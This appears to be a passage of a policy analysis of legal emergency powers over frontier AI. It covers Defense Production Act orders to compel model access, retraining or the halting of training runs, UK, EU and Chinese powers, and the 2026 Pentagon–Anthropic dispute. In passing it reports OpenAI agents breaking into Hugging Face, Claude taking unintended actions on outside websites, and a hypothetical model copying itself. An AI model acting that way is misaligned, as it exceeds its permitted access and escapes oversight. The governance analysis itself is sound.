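- The buyer won't meet the seller's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". This could matter for safety tests, because evaluators may want to try out cyberattacks that a cloud provider's usage rules forbid.
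- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A provider that has never offered a cluster cut off from the internet could refuse to build one.
- The supplier produces the item or service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A developer that trains models on its own machines and rents none of them out could use this ground, though a cloud company could not.
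- The supplier cannot deliver by the date requested. In this case it must reject the order, but it has to name the earliest date it can manage and offer to accept on that basis. Ordinary commercial commitments are no excuse. An earlier rated order of the same or a higher grade is.

The Commerce Department can override the first three grounds. Since Commerce also employs the evaluators in this example, those grounds might not protect the provider much.

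Even if every step works, the order only gets the evaluators computers, and they also need the model. If the developer sells access to it, a second rated order can put the evaluators ahead of other customers, but an unreleased model is an item the developer does not supply to anyone. The easiest use of the DPA is therefore least helpful with unreleased models, the models a government would most want to examine near the threshold.

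### A model without limits and a retrained model

The leading analysis of how far the DPA can go against an unwilling AI developer came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company dropped its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein pointed out the next day that the government might want the existing model without the contractual limits, or might want Anthropic to retrain the model so that it would no longer refuse.

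On the first demand, the government would argue that Claude without the usage limits is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government is ordering a new product. The regulation gives Anthropic some help, because a supplier may refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. The Pentagon had signed a contract containing these limits, which makes it harder to argue that they are not regular terms. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and the government could instead rely on the allocation power, under which the president may set conditions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side had a certain win. Rozenshtein suggests that the breadth of the allocation language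 arguably favors the government.

Compelled retraining is harder to defend, since a model trained to behave differently looks much more like a new product. Whether the act can compel a company to make something new has long been disputed. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker reads the act more narrowly and thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The wording gives him some support, because the act ties forced acceptance to the purpose of "assuring such priority", and priority concerns the order in which a company does its work. The government's best reply is that the act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require clearer language.

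The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because Congress intended that act to compel companies. But Rozenshtein thinks the episode shows how reluctant judges may be to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

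Forcing a developer to retrain its model would also raise a First Amendment problem. If a developer's choices about how its model responds are editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of articles, forcing it to change them compels it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Nobody knows how the ruling would apply to a language model.

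These arguments would apply equally to an order meant to make a model safer. A government that told a developer to add safeguards, or to train a dangerous ability out of its model, would also be demanding a product the company does not make. The government's case would be somewhat stronger if the order concerned, for example, the design of nerve agents, where the developer has a weaker claim to be expressing a point of view.

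Because of the criminal penalties, a company in this position would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The threat alone might be enough. Baker observes that an agency can sometimes get what it wants through consultation merely because it might have the power to compel. But Hegseth weakened his threat by also calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Rozenshtein says is hard to reconcile with a claim that the country cannot do without the company's technology.

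### Could the act stop a training run?

In the previous section's hypothetical, the president wants to stop a training run by a purely American company in its own data center. A priority order is the wrong tool because the government does not want to buy anything, so the remaining option is allocation.

The government would probably argue from the Act's text that a data center is a facility, chips are materials and computing time is a service. The president may allocate all of these on any conditions that national defense seems to require, and national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A lawyer could therefore draft an order that lets the owner keep a computing cluster on condition that nobody uses it for a particular training run. The Commerce Department's regulation supports this reading. It lists three types of allocation order: a set-aside, which reserves capacity for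 government orders; an allotment, which caps how much of something may go to a given use; and a directive, which can, for example, require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of selected facilities.

There are also precedents for using these powers to stop production. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which ran American industry during the Second World War, ordered most of the country's gold mines to close. It acted under a statute that let the president allocate materials and facilities, and Congress copied that wording almost exactly into the DPA eight years later. The mine owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958. In late 1951 the National Production Authority used the DPA itself to stop production of a new technology, banning the manufacture of color television sets for the public.

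The company would reply that in both cases officials wanted to use the resources they freed. The mines had to close so that miners and machinery could move to copper, and the television ban was meant to save materials for the war. Allocating something means deciding who gets it, and an order that leaves 100,000 chips idle gives them to nobody. Commerce's policy is to allocate only when priority orders cannot meet the government's needs or would badly disrupt the economy. The rest of Title I is about getting things made and delivered to those who need them, and a judge could interpret "allocate" in that light, much as the Supreme Court interpreted "regulate" in the tariff case by looking at the verbs around it. The major questions doctrine would make the order harder to defend if it set a precedent for deciding which companies may develop AI.

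The government has a decent answer to part of this objection. Congress wrote the DPA expressly to direct private industry, so a court could not treat it as an obscure clause that officials had stretched into a broad economic power. But the Act's clear language covers allocating resources on conditions, and little of it addresses using that power to prevent a product from existing. An order simply to stop development would probably lose in court, though that is less certain than it would be under any of the laws in the previous section.

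An order that diverts the machines to another use is much easier to defend. Suppose the government reserves part of the cluster for work it really needs, such as testing the model or searching power-grid software for weaknesses. If it takes a share s of the chips, and the run slows in proportion, the remaining training takes 1/(1 − s) times as long:

- With half the chips taken, a run with 8 weeks left needs 16.
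- With three quarters taken, it needs 32.

The second order would add 24 weeks to a 26-week window. The company could shorten the delay by canceling experiments to free up chips or by moving the run to data centers the order didn't cover.

The government's stated reason for diverting the chips would have to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason appeared contrived. A judge would ask whether evaluators could use 75,000 chips for 32 weeks, and internal emails about stopping the run would weaken the government's case. Commerce's regulation also requires an allocation order to have start and end dates, and forbids orders that make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Officials would be much better placed if they planned such an order beforehand, with a list of enough defensive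 work to fill a big cluster, than if they looked for a purpose afterwards.

### The expiry date

The DPA has contained a sunset clause since 1950. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times but has missed the deadline twice in the past 40 years. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used older statutes to keep military orders moving, but those cover goods for the armed forces and would be little help with a civilian safety test.

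The act lapsed a second time after September 30, 2025, when a budget dispute also shut down much of the government. On November 12 the president signed a stopgap law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), that revived the act until January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. During the six-week lapse, the president could not have issued a new priority or allocation order to an AI developer under the DPA, even in an emergency.

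Four provisions have no expiry date and survive a lapse: the ban on wage and price controls without approval from Congress, the protection from liability for companies that comply, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the foreign-investment review. During a lapse, the government could still help developers agree to slow down together, but it could not compel any of them. It is unclear whether the information power also survives. Its own wording extends it for two years after the act ends, but it is not on the list of surviving provisions, and a company subpoenaed during a lapse would surely raise this.

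The act did not lapse on September 30, 2026, because Congress had already extended it to December 11. The extension was one sentence in a stopgap spending law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on September 2.

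The act therefore expires on the same day as the government's funding. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), dated November 30, lists both the spending deal and the annual defense bill as unfinished. These are the two measures most likely to include another renewal. If neither passes in time and Congress does not renew the act separately, it will lapse again, as it did in 2025, even if nothing in the act itself is in dispute.

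### The critics and the attempt to narrow the act

Much of the criticism concerns money. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to turn a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. Some members of Congress objected when President Biden used Title III for clean energy. In April 2026 President Trump used it for natural gas and other energy projects. In October the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries, and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported a further determination that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), published that same month, covered spending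 that included a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

This record would be weaker support for an order against an AI developer than it looks, though a president might cite it to show that national defense now means almost anything. Companies that receive subsidies have no reason to sue, so the broad reading has rarely been challenged in court. An unwilling developer facing a Title I order would have a reason to sue.

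A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would limit the president's use of the Title I priority power to addressing national emergencies that the president has declared, natural disasters declared under federal disaster law, and public health emergencies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

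The bill's new condition, a declared national emergency, would cause little delay in an AI emergency. A declaration is quick, and the president might be able to cite one of the several dozen national emergencies already in force. But the president would have to state a reason publicly, and a company could use the new argument that the order does not address the declared emergency. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic arose from a disagreement over contract terms, and under the bill the administration would have had to explain what emergency it was addressing. The bill would also extend the act to September 30, 2031, so Congress would not need more stopgap renewals like those of the past year.

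## Emergency powers over AI in the UK, the European Union and China

An American president must find a statute that authorizes a given emergency order. British ministers already have a law that authorizes almost any such order, so the open questions are whether an AI crisis would count as an emergency and whether the machines involved are in Britain. The European Union's strongest power over AI comes from product regulation and does not require a declared emergency. China has added AI to its general system for handling disasters.

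| | UK: Civil Contingencies Act | EU: AI Act | EU: internal-market emergency law | China: Emergency Response Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if waiting is dangerous | The European Commission | The Council of member governments, on a proposal from the Commission | Governments from the county upward, and the State Council for the gravest cases |
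| What they may order | Nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do | Information, access to the model, safety measures, withdrawal | Information, and priority for crisis goods | Closures, a stop to business activity, requisition |
| How fast | The same day | Probably weeks | Probably weeks | Hours or days |
| For how long | 30 days, renewable | No set limit | Six months, renewable | Until officials judge the danger over |
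| Who can stop it | Either House of Parliament, or the courts | The EU courts | The Council, or the EU courts | In practice, higher officials |

### The Civil Contingencies Act

The UK Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act in 2004 to replace emergency laws that went back to 1920. Part 2, which covers emergency powers, defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. It limits the meaning of damage to human welfare to loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of health services, transport, communications or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

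A model attacking hospitals or the power grid would plainly qualify as an emergency. A model that might soon do so probably would too, because the definition depends on the threat of damage and the act covers an emergency that "is about to occur". But the list leaves out some of what people fear from transformative AI, such as sudden mass unemployment or a company becoming more powerful than the state. Ministers can add only the disruption of a particular supply, system, facility or service, and only after both Houses of Parliament approve a draft.

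Ministers must also be satisfied that regulations are necessary to deal with some aspect of the emergency, and that the need is urgent. The necessity test is generous because ministers can use emergency regulations even if another statute might do the job, provided that relying on that statute, or finding out whether they could, would risk serious delay. Doubt about whether an old law covers AI therefore helps a British minister justify emergency regulations, whereas in the United States it is a company's best argument against using that law.

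The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do. The statute expressly mentions requisitioning or destroying property, with or without compensation, banning specified activities, overriding other legislation and deploying the armed forces. However, the regulations cannot impose conscription, ban strikes, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself.

Suppose the company in the earlier hypothetical were training its model in a data center outside London. A minister could ban the training run, take over the building or send in engineers to shut off the machines. The measure would have to be proportionate and compatible with human rights, including the owner's right to property, and a court could strike it down. The act allows criminal penalties of at most three months in prison or a fine in a magistrates' court, so the minister would want physical control of the site if the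 company refused to comply.

Ministers can control the model itself only if a copy of its weights is in the UK. An emergency under the act can begin abroad, but the regulations must name the parts of the UK where they apply. If the weights are on servers in Virginia, a minister can forbid British companies to use the model but can do little about the model itself.

Ministers can act very quickly. Normally the King makes the regulations on their advice, but if arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. Halting a training run throughout a 26-week window would take seven consecutive sets of regulations, and both Houses would have to approve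 at least the first six.

These powers are untested. Throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on other laws, including the Coronavirus Act 2020. BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide for social workers, notes that neither of two big changes to care law in that period came from the 2004 act. Officials facing an AI emergency would have no earlier regulations to copy and no court rulings on the limits of their powers.

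The British government might not have planned for a sudden AI crisis. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it rates as less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a slow influence on other risks rather than a possible sudden crisis.

### A proposed kill switch for data centers

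The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring data centers under Britain's cybersecurity rules and let the government give directions to regulated companies. In February a minister told the committee examining the bill that the government could require a regulated company to take any action "necessary and proportionate for national security" when a threat of compromise arose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). That power might extend to ordering a data center to disconnect a customer whose AI agents were breaking into other networks. The power fits a training run badly, because training doesn't by itself compromise anyone's systems.

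The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct power. His clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, for example to critical infrastructure or to life on a large scale. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

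The clause would not have covered a crisis involving an unreleased model inside a laboratory, because it applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. It also required that a compromise had already happened, so a minister who expected one soon would still have had to use the 2004 act.

Its duties on data center operators would probably have been more useful than the shutdown power. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister, rehearse regularly, and complete a review before switching back on. A minister can already order a shutdown under the 2004 act, but the operator may never have practiced one, and these duties would have made the order faster to enforce.

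The Commons never voted on the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that MPs voted on during June 16, and Sobel's is not one of them. The idea came back in September, when members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

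The UK government first sought information about AI incidents. On October 12 Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and were considering how companies could report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow in later legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers, with wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run their own tests, and penalize those that refuse.

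None of this is law yet. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill returns to the Lords on December 7. If it passes, regulated companies will have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. That would help with detection, but only at companies the rules cover.

### What the European Commission can demand under the AI Act

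The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in that group, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will reach it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

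The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office, and has been able to do so since August 2, 2026. It can take three kinds of step:

- It can demand documents and information, with a deadline.
- If the documents don't settle the question, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint outside experts and ask for access through the normal interface or to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.
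- It can ask the provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The act calls the last step a "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A fine is the most the Commission can impose directly, because these articles give it no power to enter a building or disconnect a server.

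This is rather slow for an emergency power. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, though it can skip this step when the matter is too urgent to wait. Evaluation takes longer. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. An order to withdraw a model would have no end date, and it would stay in force during a challenge in the EU courts unless the judges suspended it.

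The act is more useful for detection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 spells out the act's duties. The code is voluntary, but a provider that hasn't signed must prove its compliance with the act some other way. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass it. They also report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. If companies make the estimates honestly, they could warn officials before a model crosses a threshold.

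The EU's AI Act is weakest on research, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that kept its best model in-house to design the next one could argue that it had placed nothing on the European market. If that argument held, the Commission would have no product to withdraw. How far the notification duty covers such a model is debatable. The act also excludes national security, which remains the responsibility of member states, so only the French government, acting under French law, could seize a data center near Paris.

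### The EU's law for internal-market emergencies

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act was a response to the first months of the pandemic, when EU countries blocked exports of masks to one another. It has applied since May 29, 2026, and its main purpose is to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis. The Council can declare a "vigilance mode" when a threat could become an emergency within six months, and an "emergency mode" when a crisis is already seriously disrupting free movement or vital supply chains.

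This law covers "man-made" crises, so it could apply to one that begins with AI. If a model's attacks stopped ports or payment systems in several countries, the Council could declare an emergency, and the Commission could then ask companies about their stocks and production. It could also ask them to put crisis orders first, although a company may decline. The law excludes semiconductors, which have their own EU statute, so it can't be used to ration AI chips. It could help Europe cope with the damage from an AI emergency, but it would do very little to stop one because it contains no power to halt a dangerous product.

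### China's four phases

China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Higher levels of government handle more severe emergencies, from counties up to the State Council, the country's cabinet. In the response phase, governments have powers that clearly cover data centers. They can close premises, restrict the use of equipment, suspend business activity that might spread the harm, and requisition property. In some public-security incidents they can also control the electricity supply to an area.

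China added AI to this system in February 2025, when the new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, though they think much of the technical work remains undone.

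The most detailed document is a guide that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. For each of the four phases, it sets out what a company should do, such as automatically monitoring its models' inputs and outputs. The guide is advisory and covers services that people already use, so little of it would apply to a laboratory whose unreleased model was rapidly improving its successor.

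Other Chinese rules have the same gap. Since 2023, providers of public-facing AI that can influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This gives Chinese regulators a checkpoint that the US government lacks, but the assessments mostly cover content, discrimination and users' rights, and the rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic abilities as well, and to have developers commit to safety measures in advance. For the response phase, they suggest cutting off both internal and public access to a dangerous model, and having cloud providers deny hardware to a model that is copying itself.

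In early 2026, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. An official response team had warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete important data. Regulators didn't need to declare an emergency to impose the restrictions. But they were giving orders to state bodies about software those bodies used, which is much easier than stopping a national champion from training its best model.

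Chinese emergency measures have no fixed end date. Governments are supposed to stop them once the danger is under control, and to report on them to the standing committee of the local people's congress. A company could in theory sue over a local order, but the judges answer to the same party as the officials who gave it. Officials can authorize measures quickly because so few people can object, but they may take longer to learn of a crisis, since their subordinates have reasons to hide bad news. At the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues.

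### Developers beyond reach

China's leading developers are in China. Emergency powers over AI are harder for Britain and the EU to use, because most frontier developers are American and do most of their training in the United States. Google DeepMind and Mistral are partial exceptions. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California, and Mistral is French but is a smaller developer. Still, if Britain or the EU ordered a halt to a training run, the machines would usually be outside its territory.

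The main remaining source of leverage is market access. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and bases fines on the company's worldwide sales. Smith explains that under the October amendment, Britain could treat a foreign developer as a critical supplier once an energy company or data center there relies on its model. Few companies would leave the European market to avoid an inspection, so these rules could plausibly get information and safety tests from American developers in ordinary times.

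The power to withdraw a model from the European market becomes weaker near the threshold of transformative AI. A company racing to build a self-improving model might accept losing its European sales for six months. Withdrawing a model also deprives Europeans of it, including defenders who use it to find security flaws, while everyone else keeps using it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith uses the figures to argue against further regulation, but they also show that companies are already willing to serve both markets later.

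Dependence on American technology also gives Washington power over Europe. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's newest models for foreigners, including British users. Four days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised the episode in the debate on the cyber bill, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). She was mainly worried about cloud computing, where Amazon and Microsoft hold an estimated 70% to 80% of the UK market. The 2004 act would let a minister requisition their British data centers, but not the staff and software in the United States that keep them running.

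Europe has a stronger hold on the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses exports of those machines. Refusing licenses would slow the building of new chip factories over several years, but it would not affect chips already installed, which are the ones that matter if governments have only months to act.

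Britain's most useful asset in an emergency may be early knowledge. Its AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models, some before release, and Narayan confirmed that it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government that learns of a dangerous capability early can harden its own networks and press Washington to act, even if it cannot stop the model. But the institute has this access only by agreement, and Narayan's statement described weeks of talks with the developers and the US government to "retain" it.

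## How the US government dealt with AI companies in 2026

The US government has American AI developers on its own soil, whereas Britain has to negotiate for access to them. In 2026 the US government repeatedly fought or bargained with these companies. Those episodes are the closest thing available to direct observation of a government under pressure from fast-moving AI. The table lists the main ones, with the number of days between each event and the response.

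| Event | Response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| February 26: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | February 27: the president orders every federal agency to stop using its models | 1 |
| February 27: the president's order | March 26: a federal judge in California suspends it | 27 |
| February 27: the president's order | August 27: the same judge rules against the government | 181 |
| March 9: Anthropic asks an appeals court to overturn the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label | September 25: the court upholds the label | 200 |
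| April 7: Anthropic announces its Mythos model | June 2: the president signs an order on voluntary testing | 56 |
| June 12: the Commerce Department demands a license for foreign access to two models | June 12: Anthropic withdraws both models | 0 |
| July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | November 16: California sues OpenAI | 108 to 138 |
| September 29: AI executives sign an accord at the White House | October 15: a federal task force holds its first official meeting | 16 |
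| October 9: Anthropic discloses unintended actions by Claude on outside websites | By October 16: the task force warns developers against late reporting | 7 at most |

### An ultimatum with a three-day deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputes. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

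On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that some experts thought such a use would be unprecedented.

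Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would get six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

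The legal work came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on March 3. One of the laws he relied on dates from 2010, when Congress worried that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems after consulting procurement officials, finding in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, and notifying Congress. It gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban on contractors, and that the Pentagon had made procedural errors in applying the label itself.

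The announcements took effect long before those concessions. The federal purchasing agency suspended Claude on the same Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about the relationship, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The threat had a quick effect, but it didn't get the Pentagon what it had asked for. Anthropic never agreed to unrestricted use, and the government did not follow through on its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon got another supplier instead, because OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours. That outcome depended on a competitor having a comparable product. If only one company had a self-improving model and officials wanted something from it, cutting it off would hurt them more than it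 hurt the company, and they would have to choose between persuading the company and actually compelling it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under the second go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful. Her main reason was that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin also saw a contradiction between the label and Hegseth's threat, days earlier, to use the Defense Production Act. On March 4, the day after the government's risk finding, Michael emailed Amodei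 about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

The ruling's discussion of notice is more useful to emergency planners. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to tell a company what it is accused of and hear its answer before taking away something it has a right to. Judges make an exception for real urgency, such as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money, because a warning would let the group move the money first. The Pentagon claimed no comparable need, and Lin wrote that "no exigency has been shown". The Pentagon also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggested that the matter was not urgent.

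The exception could cover a genuine AI emergency. If a developer could copy a dangerous model to servers abroad after receiving a warning, officials would have a good argument for acting first and holding the hearing later. They would still need to write down the specific reason for haste, but a few pages might be enough if they described a real danger, and officials could prepare most of the form in advance.

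A hearing would also have corrected a mistake. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers ended up defending a narrower concern, that future versions might contain hidden flaws. An official who acts on a misunderstanding of how a model works could do serious damage in an emergency, and the company's engineers may be the only people able to point out the error in time.

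Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin demanded too much. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, Thayer (2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The appeals court in Washington was closer to that view. Its case concerned section 4713 of the federal contracting code, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department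 of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the judges focused on how unpredictable and opaque AI models are. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On September 25, a federal court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, allowing the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

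The two rulings can both stand because the courts applied different statutes, but the courts disagree about how much evidence officials need when they fear what a developer might build into a model that nobody can fully inspect. Lin objected that every large model is a black box, so opacity alone is no reason to single out one company. Katsas found the department's fear of this particular developer reasonable enough to justify excluding it. Officials near the threshold of transformative AI would probably have the same kind of evidence, a suspicion about an opaque system, and Katsas's approach would help them much more. But both cases concern what the government buys, and neither would help an official who wanted to stop a company from building a model.

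The timing of the court rulings matters as much as their reasoning. Lin's final ruling came 181 days after the president's post, just under 26 weeks. In a window of that length, only the preliminary decisions would have come early enough to affect events, and in this dispute they conflicted.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has overturned three major panel rulings that favored the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon is allowed to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Lin's ruling never required anyone to keep using Claude.

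The rest of the government was less hostile. In April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before offering the model outside the company. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it that month. Anthropic told the government about a powerful new model even while suing it, which is encouraging for detection. But the White House was holding what Anthropic described as productive talks with the company while the Pentagon called it an unacceptable threat, and a foreign government or a nervous cloud provider would have struggled to tell which position was official.

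### A testing order cut to 30 days

Mythos was good enough at finding security flaws to change the administration's approach to testing. In May officials drafted an order that would have developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before wider use. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but canceled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). He also said the draft "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

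He signed a revised version on June 2, twelve days later. It set the following process in motion:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies and the White House were to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. Using those measurements, officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
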